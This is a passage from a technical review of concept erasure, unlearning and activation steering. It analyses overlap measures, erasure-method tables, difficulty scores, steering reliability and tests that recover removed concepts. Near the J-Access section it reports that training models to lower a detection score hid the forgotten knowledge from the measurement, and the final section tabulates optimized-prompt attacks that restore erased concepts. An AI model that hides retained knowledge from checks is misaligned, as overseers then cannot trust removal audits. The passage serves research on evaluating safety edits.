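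The overlap coefficient κ (kappa) is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

κ = (volume of the target's region shared with any other concept) / (volume of the target's region)

A κ of 0 means no other concept overlaps the concept's region, and a κ of 1 means other concepts cover all of it.

Computing volumes in so many dimensions is impractical, so the researchers estimate κ from samples. They write 50 prompts about horses, then repeat them with "horse" replaced by each of ten likely relatives and three unrelated things, such as a cactus. A relative counts as a neighbour if its average activation is close enough to the average for horses. They set ρ to the median distance between two horse samples and estimate κ as the fraction of horse samples that have a neighbour's sample within ρ.

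The estimates were 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles. The number of neighbours doesn't explain the difference, since castles have six and horses have seven. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse samples, while each castle neighbour covers 5% to 12% of the castle samples.

Wang and colleagues' description of the estimator is probably incomplete. They report that the castle estimate stays at 0.27 under a stricter cutoff that leaves only one neighbour, but that neighbour covers at most 12% of the samples, so it can't produce 0.27. A fraction of 50 samples also can't equal 0.27 or 0.81, because it must be a multiple of 0.02.

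### The bound on damage

The theorem relates κ to the damage that an erasure causes:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased model still draws the target. The damage, γ, is the average distance the erasure moves the activations of prompts about other concepts. L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the activations.

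If a prompt always produced a horse before the erasure and does so with probability at most ε afterward, the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. It falls by at most L for each unit the activation moves, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations in the horse region, and those activations move just as far, the average movement over all prompts about other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

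With perfect erasure (ε = 0) and the same L, the minimum damage is 0.27/L for castles and 0.81/L for horses, three times as much. Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts, which would make the minimum 1.6 units for castles and 4.7 for horses. If κ is above zero, no method can erase the target perfectly without changing the activations for at least one other concept.

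### How much the proof assumes

This bound depends on assumptions about the model, unlike the earlier bound for two directions at an angle, which followed from geometry alone. Making one of those assumptions amounts to assuming most of the conclusion.

The proof assumes that erasure moves every prompt whose activation lies in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, whatever the prompt produces. If the target is horses, horse prompts do have to move, because their pictures have to change. But a prompt for a donkey in a field can lie in the same region, and it doesn't have to move because its picture never contained a horse. By assuming that such prompts move too, the proof assumes the damage that the theorem is supposed to establish.

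The definition of L can justify part of this assumption. If a donkey prompt had the same activation as a horse prompt, it would have the same probability of producing a horse, so erasing horses would require moving it too. For a donkey prompt at a distance *d* from a horse prompt, the same reasoning gives a minimum movement of (1 − ε)/L − *d*, which falls to zero as *d* grows. The proof instead applies the full minimum to everything within ρ on the grounds that displacement varies continuously, but continuity doesn't guarantee that the minimum stays the same.

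The proof also assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts land in the overlap, but κ is a share of the target's region. The researchers' main vocabulary has 65 concepts, including seven neighbours of the horse, and they report that the horse's overlap with the rest is negligible. If so, at most 7/64, or 11%, of the prompts about other concepts could land in the horse region, while the proof requires 81%.

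Even a sound bound on how far activations move wouldn't bound the visible damage. L sets only the maximum change in a picture for a given movement, so an activation can move a long way without changing the picture. For example, when the researchers erased dogs, ESD moved the activations for related prompts by an average of 235 units and STEREO by 257, but the model could still draw 93.5% of the related concepts after ESD and only 1.8% after STEREO.

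To check the displacement assumption, Wang and colleagues erased the concept of horses with six methods and measured how far prompts moved on average. One method, TRUST, moved horse prompts by 15.8 units, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1. Movement does spread mostly to related concepts, but the assumption is about every prompt, which an average can't confirm. Whether κ forecasts damage therefore has to be tested in the experiments.

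### Thirteen methods on five targets

For each target, the researchers generated pictures from prompts that named it, prompts that named its neighbours, and indirect prompts built from words that often appear with it in captions, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for horses. A classifier then labelled the pictures. The table gives the average percentage of pictures from direct prompts that did not contain the target, and the classifier's accuracy on neighbours as a percentage of its accuracy before erasure.

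| Method | How it works | Target erased | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Rewrites weights by formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | Does the same, then removes inputs that restore the target | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tunes cross-attention | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | Fine-tunes weights chosen by gradient | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| EDiff | Fine-tunes for erasure and retention together | 79.4 | 73.4 |
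| CPE | Trains small added gates | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | Fine-tunes selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | Finds inputs that restore the target, then erases those too | 98.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | Changes the prompt's vectors | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | Suppresses learned features | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Guides denoising away from the target | 99.6 | 58.8 |
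| SAFREE | Filters the prompt's vectors | 91.4 | 64.7 |

(The published average for STEREO's erasure is 99.8, but its scores for the five targets average 98.5.)

No method averaged both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts, though TRUST came closest. Methods that preserved more of the neighbouring concepts tended to still produce the erased concept. Indirect prompts produced the target in 24.5% of pictures after SEOT and 3.5% after STEREO, compared with 58.7% in the original model. For dogs, SEOT did not lower the rate, which was 30% compared with 27% in the original model.

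We can attribute a trade-off between methods to overlap only if the results also differ between targets in the way κ predicts. The next table shows the percentage of neighbours kept for each target, with κ in brackets, for the seven methods with separate results.

| Method | Castle (0.27) | Cat (0.77) | Horse (0.81) | Bear (0.82) | Dog (0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 83.0 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 58.0 | 93.5 |
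| SalUn | 67.6 | 73.0 | 39.4 | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| EDiff | 87.4 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 56.8 | 80.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 83.1 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 63.1 |
| STEREO | 32.0 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| SEOT | 98.2 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 64.1 | 84.2 |
| SAeUron | – | 85.6 | 82.5 | 63.5 | 4.3 |

For AdvUnlearn, STEREO and SAeUron, damage to the neighbours grew with each increase in κ. AdvUnlearn and STEREO are the most informative because they erased at least 93% of every target, so differences in erasure strength can't explain much of the pattern. ESD doesn't show this pattern, but its erasure varied more. It removed 94.5% of bears, whose neighbours were damaged most, and only 75% of dogs, whose neighbours were damaged least.

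Five targets are few, and the estimates for horses and bears differ by less than one sample in 50. Wang and colleagues therefore added snakes (0.37), fish (0.52), trees (0.63), butterflies (0.66) and cars (0.83), and tested four of the methods on them. The average share of neighbours kept fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. We ranked all ten targets together for STEREO and found a correlation of −0.81 between κ and the share of neighbours kept. This is reasonably good evidence that κ forecasts which targets will cause more damage when a very thorough method erases them. It is a poor guide to the amount of damage, since STEREO lost two thirds of the neighbours even when erasing castles.

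Low overlap also seems to make a clean erasure possible. Only three combinations of method and target passed both thresholds, 90 for erasure and 80 for neighbours: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles, and ESD on snakes. Castles and snakes are the two targets with the lowest κ. This result depends on the cutoff, since ESD scored 94.5 and 79.2 on fish and missed the neighbour threshold by less than a point.

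The researchers also tried to test the bound numerically. They measured how far each method moved the neighbours' activations in a later layer and calculated the L for which the bound would hold exactly. For STEREO, L was nearly the same for all five original targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which they take as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. But they combined movement in the later layer with κ from the middle layer, and the theorem needs both from the same layer. In the later layer, κ is 0.39 for castles and only 0.36 for cats. With κ from that layer, L is no longer nearly constant and ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

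### Neighbours that are also examples of the target

Many of the neighbours are kinds of the target. All five for dogs are dogs (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers), and four of the seven for horses are horses (ponies, mares, stallions and foals). Someone who wants a model to stop drawing dogs would presumably want it to stop drawing labradors too, so STEREO's 1.8% could count as a success. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts* treats a subtype that survives erasure as a leak.

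This also gives a second explanation for the pattern across the original targets. The share of neighbours that are kinds of the target is 5 in 5 for dogs, 4 in 5 for bears, 4 in 7 for horses, 1 in 5 for cats, and at most 1 in 6 for castles (a keep is part of a castle). This share ranks the targets in the same order as κ, so a developer could have made the same forecast using a dictionary. The explanation fails for the added targets. The snake's neighbours are all snakes, but its κ is low and ESD kept most of them. Separate scores for donkeys and mares would show how much of the reported damage affects things a developer would want to keep.

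### Where κ stops being reliable

The value of κ depends on the layer and step at which researchers measure it. For castles, it falls from 0.77 at step 10 of 50 to 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. At step 10, castles look almost as crowded as horses, whose estimate is 0.80. Across six layers, the castle estimate ranges from 0 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues rely on the targets' ranking by κ, which is more stable than the values, but a developer who wants to erase a single concept has only the value to use.

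The estimates don't carry over between models either. In SDXL, κ is 0.65 for cats, 0.72 for castles and 0.92 for dogs. ESD kept 90.9%, 85.0% and 77.1% of their neighbours, respectively, which matches the predicted order, but this is one method and three targets. In Flux, a newer generator, the researchers had to use a substitute measure, which was near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. ESD still did selective damage there, keeping 36% to 41% of neighbours and at least 95% of unrelated concepts, but no κ forecast of that damage is available.

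Wang and colleagues tested ten targets, all of them objects. They suggest that Monet's style would have a high κ because of the other Impressionists. Nobody yet knows whether overlap explains the gap between styles and objects in UnlearnCanvas.

### A map of which concepts suffer

A developer may also want to know *which* concepts an erasure will damage. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied this with 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time and generated 500 pictures of each concept. They then counted how often a classifier included the right answer in its top five guesses. The damage to concept *j* from erasing concept *e* is

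Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G₀ is the classifier's success rate on the original model's pictures and Gₑ is its rate after the erasure. The results form a graph in which each concept is a point and each link shows how much one erasure damages another concept.

Erasing a concept strongly damaged only closely related concepts. For example, erasing English springers, a breed of spaniel, damaged the other dog concepts in the set but left fire engines and churches almost unchanged. This supports using a short list of neighbours to estimate κ.

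Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. The cosine between two directions is the same both ways, so it can't predict this difference. κ can differ between two overlapping concepts because it is a share of the target's own region, but it gives only one number for each target, so it doesn't identify which related concepts are at risk.

Bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes didn't fit the map. The model got worse at drawing them whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including Taylor Swift, guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style. The original model had drawn them recognizably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors, which that model also drew poorly before erasure. This resembles the small networks, where weak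 features faded fastest. Measurement may partly explain the result too, since a small change can make a picture unrecognizable to the classifier if it was only just recognizable before. Either way, a forecast based on overlap with the target would not predict the damage to these concepts.

Erasing Van Gogh's style did little damage to the objects in the set, but the set contains no other styles, so the experiment couldn't detect damage to Monet's.

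The damage also depended on what the model learned to draw instead. Most erasure methods redirect every target to an empty prompt or a generic phrase. Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for each of several targets. A synonym did the least damage but often failed to erase the target, while unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. Because the damage from erasing the same concept from the same model can vary with the replacement, measuring the concept's representation isn't enough to fully predict it.

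### Overlap between subjects in a language model

The closest equivalent of κ for language models comes from six Wikipedia models that Wybitul and colleagues trained to have different amounts of overlap between biology and other subjects. The models fell into two groups by measured overlap, with a large gap between masking for the last 40% of training and for the last 60%. When the researchers unlearned biology with gradient ascent, the models fell into the same two groups by how much damage it caused.

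The forecast was less exact for RMU, because the model with masking for 20% of training did about as well as the models with the least overlap. These measurements also compare whole subjects across different models, so they don't show which of several facts in one model will be hardest to remove.

### Shallow and deep circuits

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to forecast that for individual examples. Their score depends on circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that matter most for a particular answer. To find a circuit, they estimate how much each connection, from a part *u* to a later part *v*, affects the answer:

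importance = (change in *u*'s activation when the input changes) × (gradient of the answer's score with respect to *v*)

A single gradient can be misleading if the model responds nonlinearly, so the method adds up gradients along a path from the original input to the changed one. It then records each circuit as a table of ones and zeros showing which connections the circuit includes.

The difficulty score compares an example's circuit with two reference circuits, one typical of examples that are easy to unlearn and the other of examples that are hard. If the similarities are s_E and s_H, then

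difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

An example with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.5 to the hard one scores 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. They used the score to choose an easy forget set and a hard one, then compared both with the usual forget set. The figures are averages over four unlearning methods, and higher is better.

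| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |

Forgetting was 14.1 points worse on the hard set and 3.3 points better on the easy one. All four methods did worse on the hard set, by 10 to 18 points. The score's correlation with text length was −0.02, so it wasn't just a measure of length.

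But the score depends on earlier unlearning runs as well as the original representation. To build the reference circuits, the researchers first unlearned the material with five random seeds and selected the examples that the model forgot easily every time or retained every time. They then extracted those examples' circuits from the original model. The score therefore measures whether a new example resembles ones that were easy or hard to unlearn in earlier runs. This could help a developer with thousands of requests, but not with the first one. The evaluation is a fair test of forecasting only if its easy and hard sets exclude the examples that supplied the reference circuits.

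The references don't depend entirely on one method. When Cheng and colleagues built them with a different unlearning objective, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76.

The circuits differed in depth. Connections more common in easy examples ran from the input to the first MLPs and between early and middle MLPs. Connections more common in hard examples joined later MLPs to each other or directly to the output. This suggests depth matters, but the comparison doesn't show why. Changing the depth of a fact's circuit while keeping the fact the same would be a better test.

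Cheng and colleagues also describe the easy circuits as compact and the hard ones as diffuse, which would support concentration as a predictor. Their evidence is that the easy examples more often share a small set of connections. But how many examples share a connection is different from how many connections each fact depends on. Ten facts could each depend on only three connections and have none in common. Shared connections might make a set easier to forget because each update affects many examples at once.

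A rival score, Memory Removal Difficulty, measures how much the probability of an answer changes when the model's weights are slightly disturbed. If the probability hardly changes, the example should be hard to unlearn. The two difficulty scores had a correlation of −0.27 on TOFU, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that they capture different things. The negative sign is a more serious problem. Examples that are harder by one score tend to be slightly easier by the other, so at most one of the scores can be a good general predictor of how hard an example is to unlearn.

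### How often the model saw a fact

A developer might be able to forecast how difficult erasure will be without looking inside the model. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that facts that appear more often in a model's training data are harder to unlearn.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies, and showed the models a sixth of the biographies ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models answered questions about people from the frequent and rare biographies almost equally well. The researchers then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one group or the other, and tested them with questions and with biographies to complete.

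In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people. But the model still completed biographies of frequently mentioned people about 20 percentage points more accurately than those of rarely mentioned people. A test that used only questions would have missed this difference. The pattern held for larger models and for two of the three unlearning methods. The third method trained the model to answer "I don't know", and accuracy on the biographies remained at least 98% for both groups.

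The researchers found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared near each other in that data, and compared facts whose typical counts differed by at least 100 times. When unlearning damaged the model's other abilities by a similar amount, the frequent facts were harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped giving a frequent fact as an answer, its score on true-or-false questions about the fact stayed above 99% of its original level.

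The groups differ in more than frequency. In the GPT-2 experiment, the extra copies used newly chosen wordings, so the frequent facts appeared in more phrasings. In OLMo's training data, common facts probably have more connections to other facts.

Frequency may affect erasure by changing how a fact is represented. A model that has seen a fact often and in many wordings may store it in more places or more strongly, and either could make it harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues didn't measure the representations, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that in image classifiers, strongly memorized examples are typically harder to unlearn. A model can memorize an unusual picture without seeing it often, so memorization and frequency may need separate measurements.

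Any measurement of representation should therefore predict how well erasure will work better than a simple count of how often the concept appears in the training data. This includes κ, since Wang and colleagues didn't control for frequency, and dogs and cats are probably more common than castles in Stable Diffusion's training images. The circuit score should also be compared with frequency, at least on facts that a model learned in ordinary training.

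### Forecasting whether a removal will last

κ predicts damage, and the circuit score and frequency predict how much a model forgets at first, but none of these measurements has yet forecast whether the forgetting lasts. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does forecast recovery, but it uses measurements taken after unlearning instead of before.

Their measure, J-Access, looks for signs of a forgotten author in the middle and later layers. They ask a question that points to the author without giving the name, and keep only the questions for which the model doesn't produce it. They then estimate which words the activations at each layer would lead to if the rest of the model acted as a linear map. If part of the name is among the top ten words, they count the author as accessible. The score compares the result with two reference models:

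score = (A_unlearned − A_clean) / (A_original − A_clean)

Here A is the share of questions on which the author is accessible, and the clean model was trained without the forget set. If A is 40% for the unlearned model, 50% for the original and 10% for the clean one, the score is 0.75, so most of the access remains.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 publicly released models made with eight unlearning methods. In 85% of the models, the forgotten authors were more accessible than in the clean model, and the median score was 0.69. Scores varied greatly by method, with a median of 0 for NPO and 1 for training on "I don't know". The second result fits the finding that this kind of training left the biographies intact.

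The researchers then trained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They gave the clean model the same training to account for anything it could learn afresh. Models with higher scores recovered the forgotten material faster and more completely, but the score couldn't predict which facts would return. The score can help a developer choose between two unlearned models, but it doesn't show that a fact's representation determines whether that fact comes back.

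The forecast also failed when the researchers trained models to lower their J-Access scores. The scores fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten material after further training than before, so the training had hidden the knowledge from the measurement. A developer who uses J-Access to check a removal therefore has to keep it out of the training objective.

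## Measurements that forecast how well steering will work

Steering changes no weights, so researchers can easily test it on dozens of behaviours. This makes it easier to use measurements of the original model to forecast how well steering will work than how well erasure will. These forecasts cover whether a developer can strengthen or weaken a behaviour while the model runs, not whether the behaviour can be permanently removed.

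### Building and scoring a steering vector

The most studied method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour. For a preference for immediate rewards, one question offers $10 now or $100 after a week. Researchers add the letter of the impatient answer to one copy and the letter of the patient answer to another. They run both copies through the model and save one layer's activations at that letter. After a few hundred such pairs, they compute

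s = (average activation with the impatient answer) − (average activation with the patient answer)

To steer the model, they add λs to that layer's activations, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model toward patience.

To score the result, they ask new questions without an answer attached and measure the model's preference:

m = logit(answer that matches the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

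A logit is the number that a model converts into a token's probability. The researchers measure m at several steering strengths, typically from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line to its average at each strength. The slope of the line is the behaviour's steerability. If the average is −2 at a strength of −1, −0.5 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1.5.

Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering is unreliable and that its success depends more on the behaviour's dataset than on the model. Later studies therefore also measure the share of inputs for which steering toward the behaviour lowers m.

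### Agreement and separation

Two measurements of the example pairs predict much of this variation. The first is directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference between the two activations in each pair.

Suppose a behaviour has two pairs, with differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with each difference is 0.95. For a second behaviour with differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0.32. The second behaviour's differences are just as large, but they point mostly in opposite directions, so averaging cancels most of them out.

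The other measurement is the discriminability index, d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. Researchers project every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculate

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋)/2]

For example, four activations with the behaviour might have positions of 2, 3, 3 and 4 on the line, and four without it −1, 0, 0 and 1. The means are 3 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, so d′ is 3/0.71, or 4.2. If the positions were instead 0, 1, 5 and 6 with the behaviour and −3, −2, 2 and 3 without it, the means would be the same, but both variances would be 6.5 and d′ would be 1.2. Two of the activations without the behaviour would lie further along the line than two of those with it, so position on the line would be a much less reliable sign of the behaviour.

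### Thirty-six behaviours in Llama 2

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested both measurements on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes and personality. They built each vector from 250 pairs, applied it at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of inputs, varying from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

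Directional agreement averaged 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.19 for the six least steerable. Across all 36 behaviours, its rank correlation was 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. It also correlated at 0.71 with d′, so the two measurements overlap considerably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports that d′ also correlated significantly with both outcomes.

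Some of the correlation with effect size probably arises because the researchers added each steering vector at its natural length, and pairs that agree produce a longer vector. In the two-pair example, a strength of 1 moves activations three times as far for the first behaviour as for the second. Braun found this pattern in the real data, where the pairs' differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Giving every vector the same length would be a fairer test. The correlation with inputs that move the wrong way is better evidence, because a longer vector should mostly change how far an input moves, not which way.

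### Where one direction is not enough

Braun's explanation is that a steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, which works only if the behaviour has roughly the same direction in every context. If different questions involve different directions, their average fits few of them well. Variation in the length of the required shift seems to be less of a problem, because the lengths of the pairs' differences varied by a similar amount, relative to the average length, for steerable and unsteerable behaviours.

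Braun also looked for better directions by training two kinds of linear classifier on the activations. Even for the least steerable behaviours, these classifiers found directions along which the two groups hardly overlapped. This is weak evidence that a behaviour can be easy to detect but hard to steer, because each classifier was trained and tested on the same 1,000 activations, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even groups with random labels. Testing the classifiers on new questions would show whether they had found the behaviour.

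The test format may cause some of the disagreement between pairs. The researchers record activations at an answer such as "A" or "B", so the difference within each pair reflects the letters as well as the behaviour. If the answer that matches the behaviour is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the rest, the letters' contribution cancels in the average but still lowers directional agreement. A low score could therefore mean that the behaviour's signal is weak compared with that of the letters, even if its direction is consistent.

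Another experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests that directional agreement doesn't itself cause good steering. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. These instructions made the pairs' directions agree much more closely, probably because every pair then contained the same two instructions, but steering didn't clearly improve. With instructions alone, 29% of inputs moved the wrong way, compared with 33% for the plain prompts, and the average effect was smaller. Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosines as low as 0.07, but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours measured with the same kind of prompt, but a developer can't make a behaviour steerable just by raising the agreement between its pairs.

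Braun considers a causal test infeasible because researchers can't control how a model represents a behaviour. Gradient masking might allow a partial test, since Wybitul and colleagues used it to vary how much biology overlapped with other subjects.

### Which measurements hold across models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. The datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

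SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance₊ + total variance₋)

This measurement resembles d′ but includes the spread of activations in every direction, not only along the steering line. They also tested manifold capacity, which measures how few dimensions a random projection needs to keep the two groups separable, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences within pairs vary along.

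The table shows each measurement's correlation with steerability. The first column gives the range across the six models, and the others pool the models.

| Measurement | Each model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
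| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset shows whether a measurement can help choose which layer to steer for a given behaviour, and controlling for layer shows whether it can help predict which behaviours will respond at a given layer. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement were useful for both. Intrinsic dimension was nearly useless for comparing behaviours at the same layer, and its correlation with steering success was negative for personas but positive for truthfulness and safety.

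The concern about vector length probably applies here too, since the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square of that length. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used only multiple-choice questions and didn't test whether steering made the models' writing worse.

Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Predictable Steering* that d′ identified the best layer to steer for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Causal tracing did not identify the best layer for editing facts, and d′ may do better because it is measured on the same activations used to build the steering vector. For behaviours with a high d′, a generated token's position on the steering line also predicted whether steering had worked on that example.

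These results may not extend to other ways of steering. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three different methods on up to 36 models and found that the methods' effectiveness varied substantially.

### Separation and overlap

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the target feature. Each activation was a sum of that feature and a random selection of others:

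x = αv₀ + Σβᵢvᵢ

v₀ is the target's direction, α is its strength, and the other terms act as noise. The researchers varied how many other features were active and the largest overlap between any two features. They then built a steering vector from examples and measured its cosine similarity with the true direction.

The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that cosine, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and −0.01 with the largest overlap. Good separation therefore seems to indicate mainly that averaging the examples has produced the right direction.

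Overlap, which helps forecast how much damage an erasure will do, was almost unrelated to separation here. If real models behave similarly, a developer could find that a concept steers well and still damage its neighbours by erasing it. However, the largest overlap between any two features may not involve the target. An experiment that varied only the target's overlap would be more informative.

### Tone, formatting and public figures

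If style-like concepts have simpler representations than facts, they should also be easier to steer. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, covering 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock personas such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as double spacing. GPT-4.1 scored each open-ended answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the target behaviour.

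| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Asking in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Personality, like tone, affects a whole answer, so their conclusion gives some support to the idea that style-like traits can be steered more reliably.

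Formatting doesn't fit the pattern, because it also affects a whole answer but its results varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing, while for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt. The categories also ranked differently when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength in another experiment. Stock personas and formatting reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Only the poor results for public figures were consistent.

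A high score after steering can also reflect how the model already behaved. *PERSONA* (2026) measured the change in score instead. Steering raised carelessness by 81.0 points but dependability by only 0.2, because the model was already about as dependable as the scale could show. A personality trait could therefore score highly in Bas and Novak's table even if steering had little effect on it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that Frising and Balcells found directions for the "Big Five" personality traits that worked well as probes but less well for steering.

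A steered model can show a trait strongly while failing to answer the question. In Bas and Novak's tests, relevance scores averaged 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompts, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that style-like traits steer more reliably in general. Public figures are harder to steer toward than most personality traits, but steering toward formatting has unpredictable results, and none of the 50 behaviours was a single fact. The difficulty of adding Marie Curie's knowledge to an answer is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to remove what the model knows about her.

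Bas and Novak found a correlation of only −0.045 between steering scores and the raw gap between positive and negative examples. This appears to contradict the results on separation, but they didn't divide the gap by the spread, as d′ does. They also compared the gap with the model's score after steering, which depends partly on its score before steering. Their result is a good reason not to rely on the raw gap, but it doesn't test d′.

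### Why a steerable concept may not be removable

Subtracting a steering vector weakens a behaviour in the output without making it harder to detect in the activations. In the example with a d′ of 4.2, the two groups had average positions of 3 and 0. Subtracting 3 from every activation moves the averages to 0 and −3. The gap and the spread don't change, so d′ is still 4.2 and a linear probe trained on the steered layer would do as well as before. Linear erasure, by contrast, closes the gap between the averages.

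Steering leaves the concept in the weights, so anyone who has them can restore the behaviour by omitting the steering vector, or strengthen it by reversing the vector's sign.

A steering vector can produce a behaviour even if the model normally produces it in another way. Wang and Veitch, for example, found that well-chosen adjustments to random attention heads could make a model more truthful. Successful steering therefore does not show that the model depends on the direction used, and erasing that direction might leave the behaviour intact.

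A high d′ means that a concept is linearly separable. This could help or hinder erasure, but none of these steering studies also erased the behaviours it steered. A direct test could use Braun's 36 behaviours, for which d′ and steerability are already known. Researchers would erase each behaviour from the weights, train the model further on unrelated material, and check whether the most steerable behaviours were more or less likely to return.

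## Tests that try to bring a removed concept back

Many researchers have run the second half of that test, though usually without measuring the original representation first. They remove a concept from a model, then look for it with optimized inputs, probes or further training. If the concept comes back and the test didn't supply it, the removal was incomplete. The reason is harder to determine, because the model may have stored the concept in more places than the edit reached, or the edit may have blocked only the model's usual way of accessing it.

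### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues designed their tests to distinguish guidance-based avoidance, which leaves an image generator able to draw the concept, from destruction-based removal, which makes it unlikely to draw the concept by any means. They used seven methods to erase each of 13 concepts (ten objects and three painters' styles) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognized the other 12 concepts in pictures prompted for them.

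| Method | Direct prompt | Optimized word vector | Optimized prompt | Added noise | Picture begun by original model | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| ESD, denoiser weights | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
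| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
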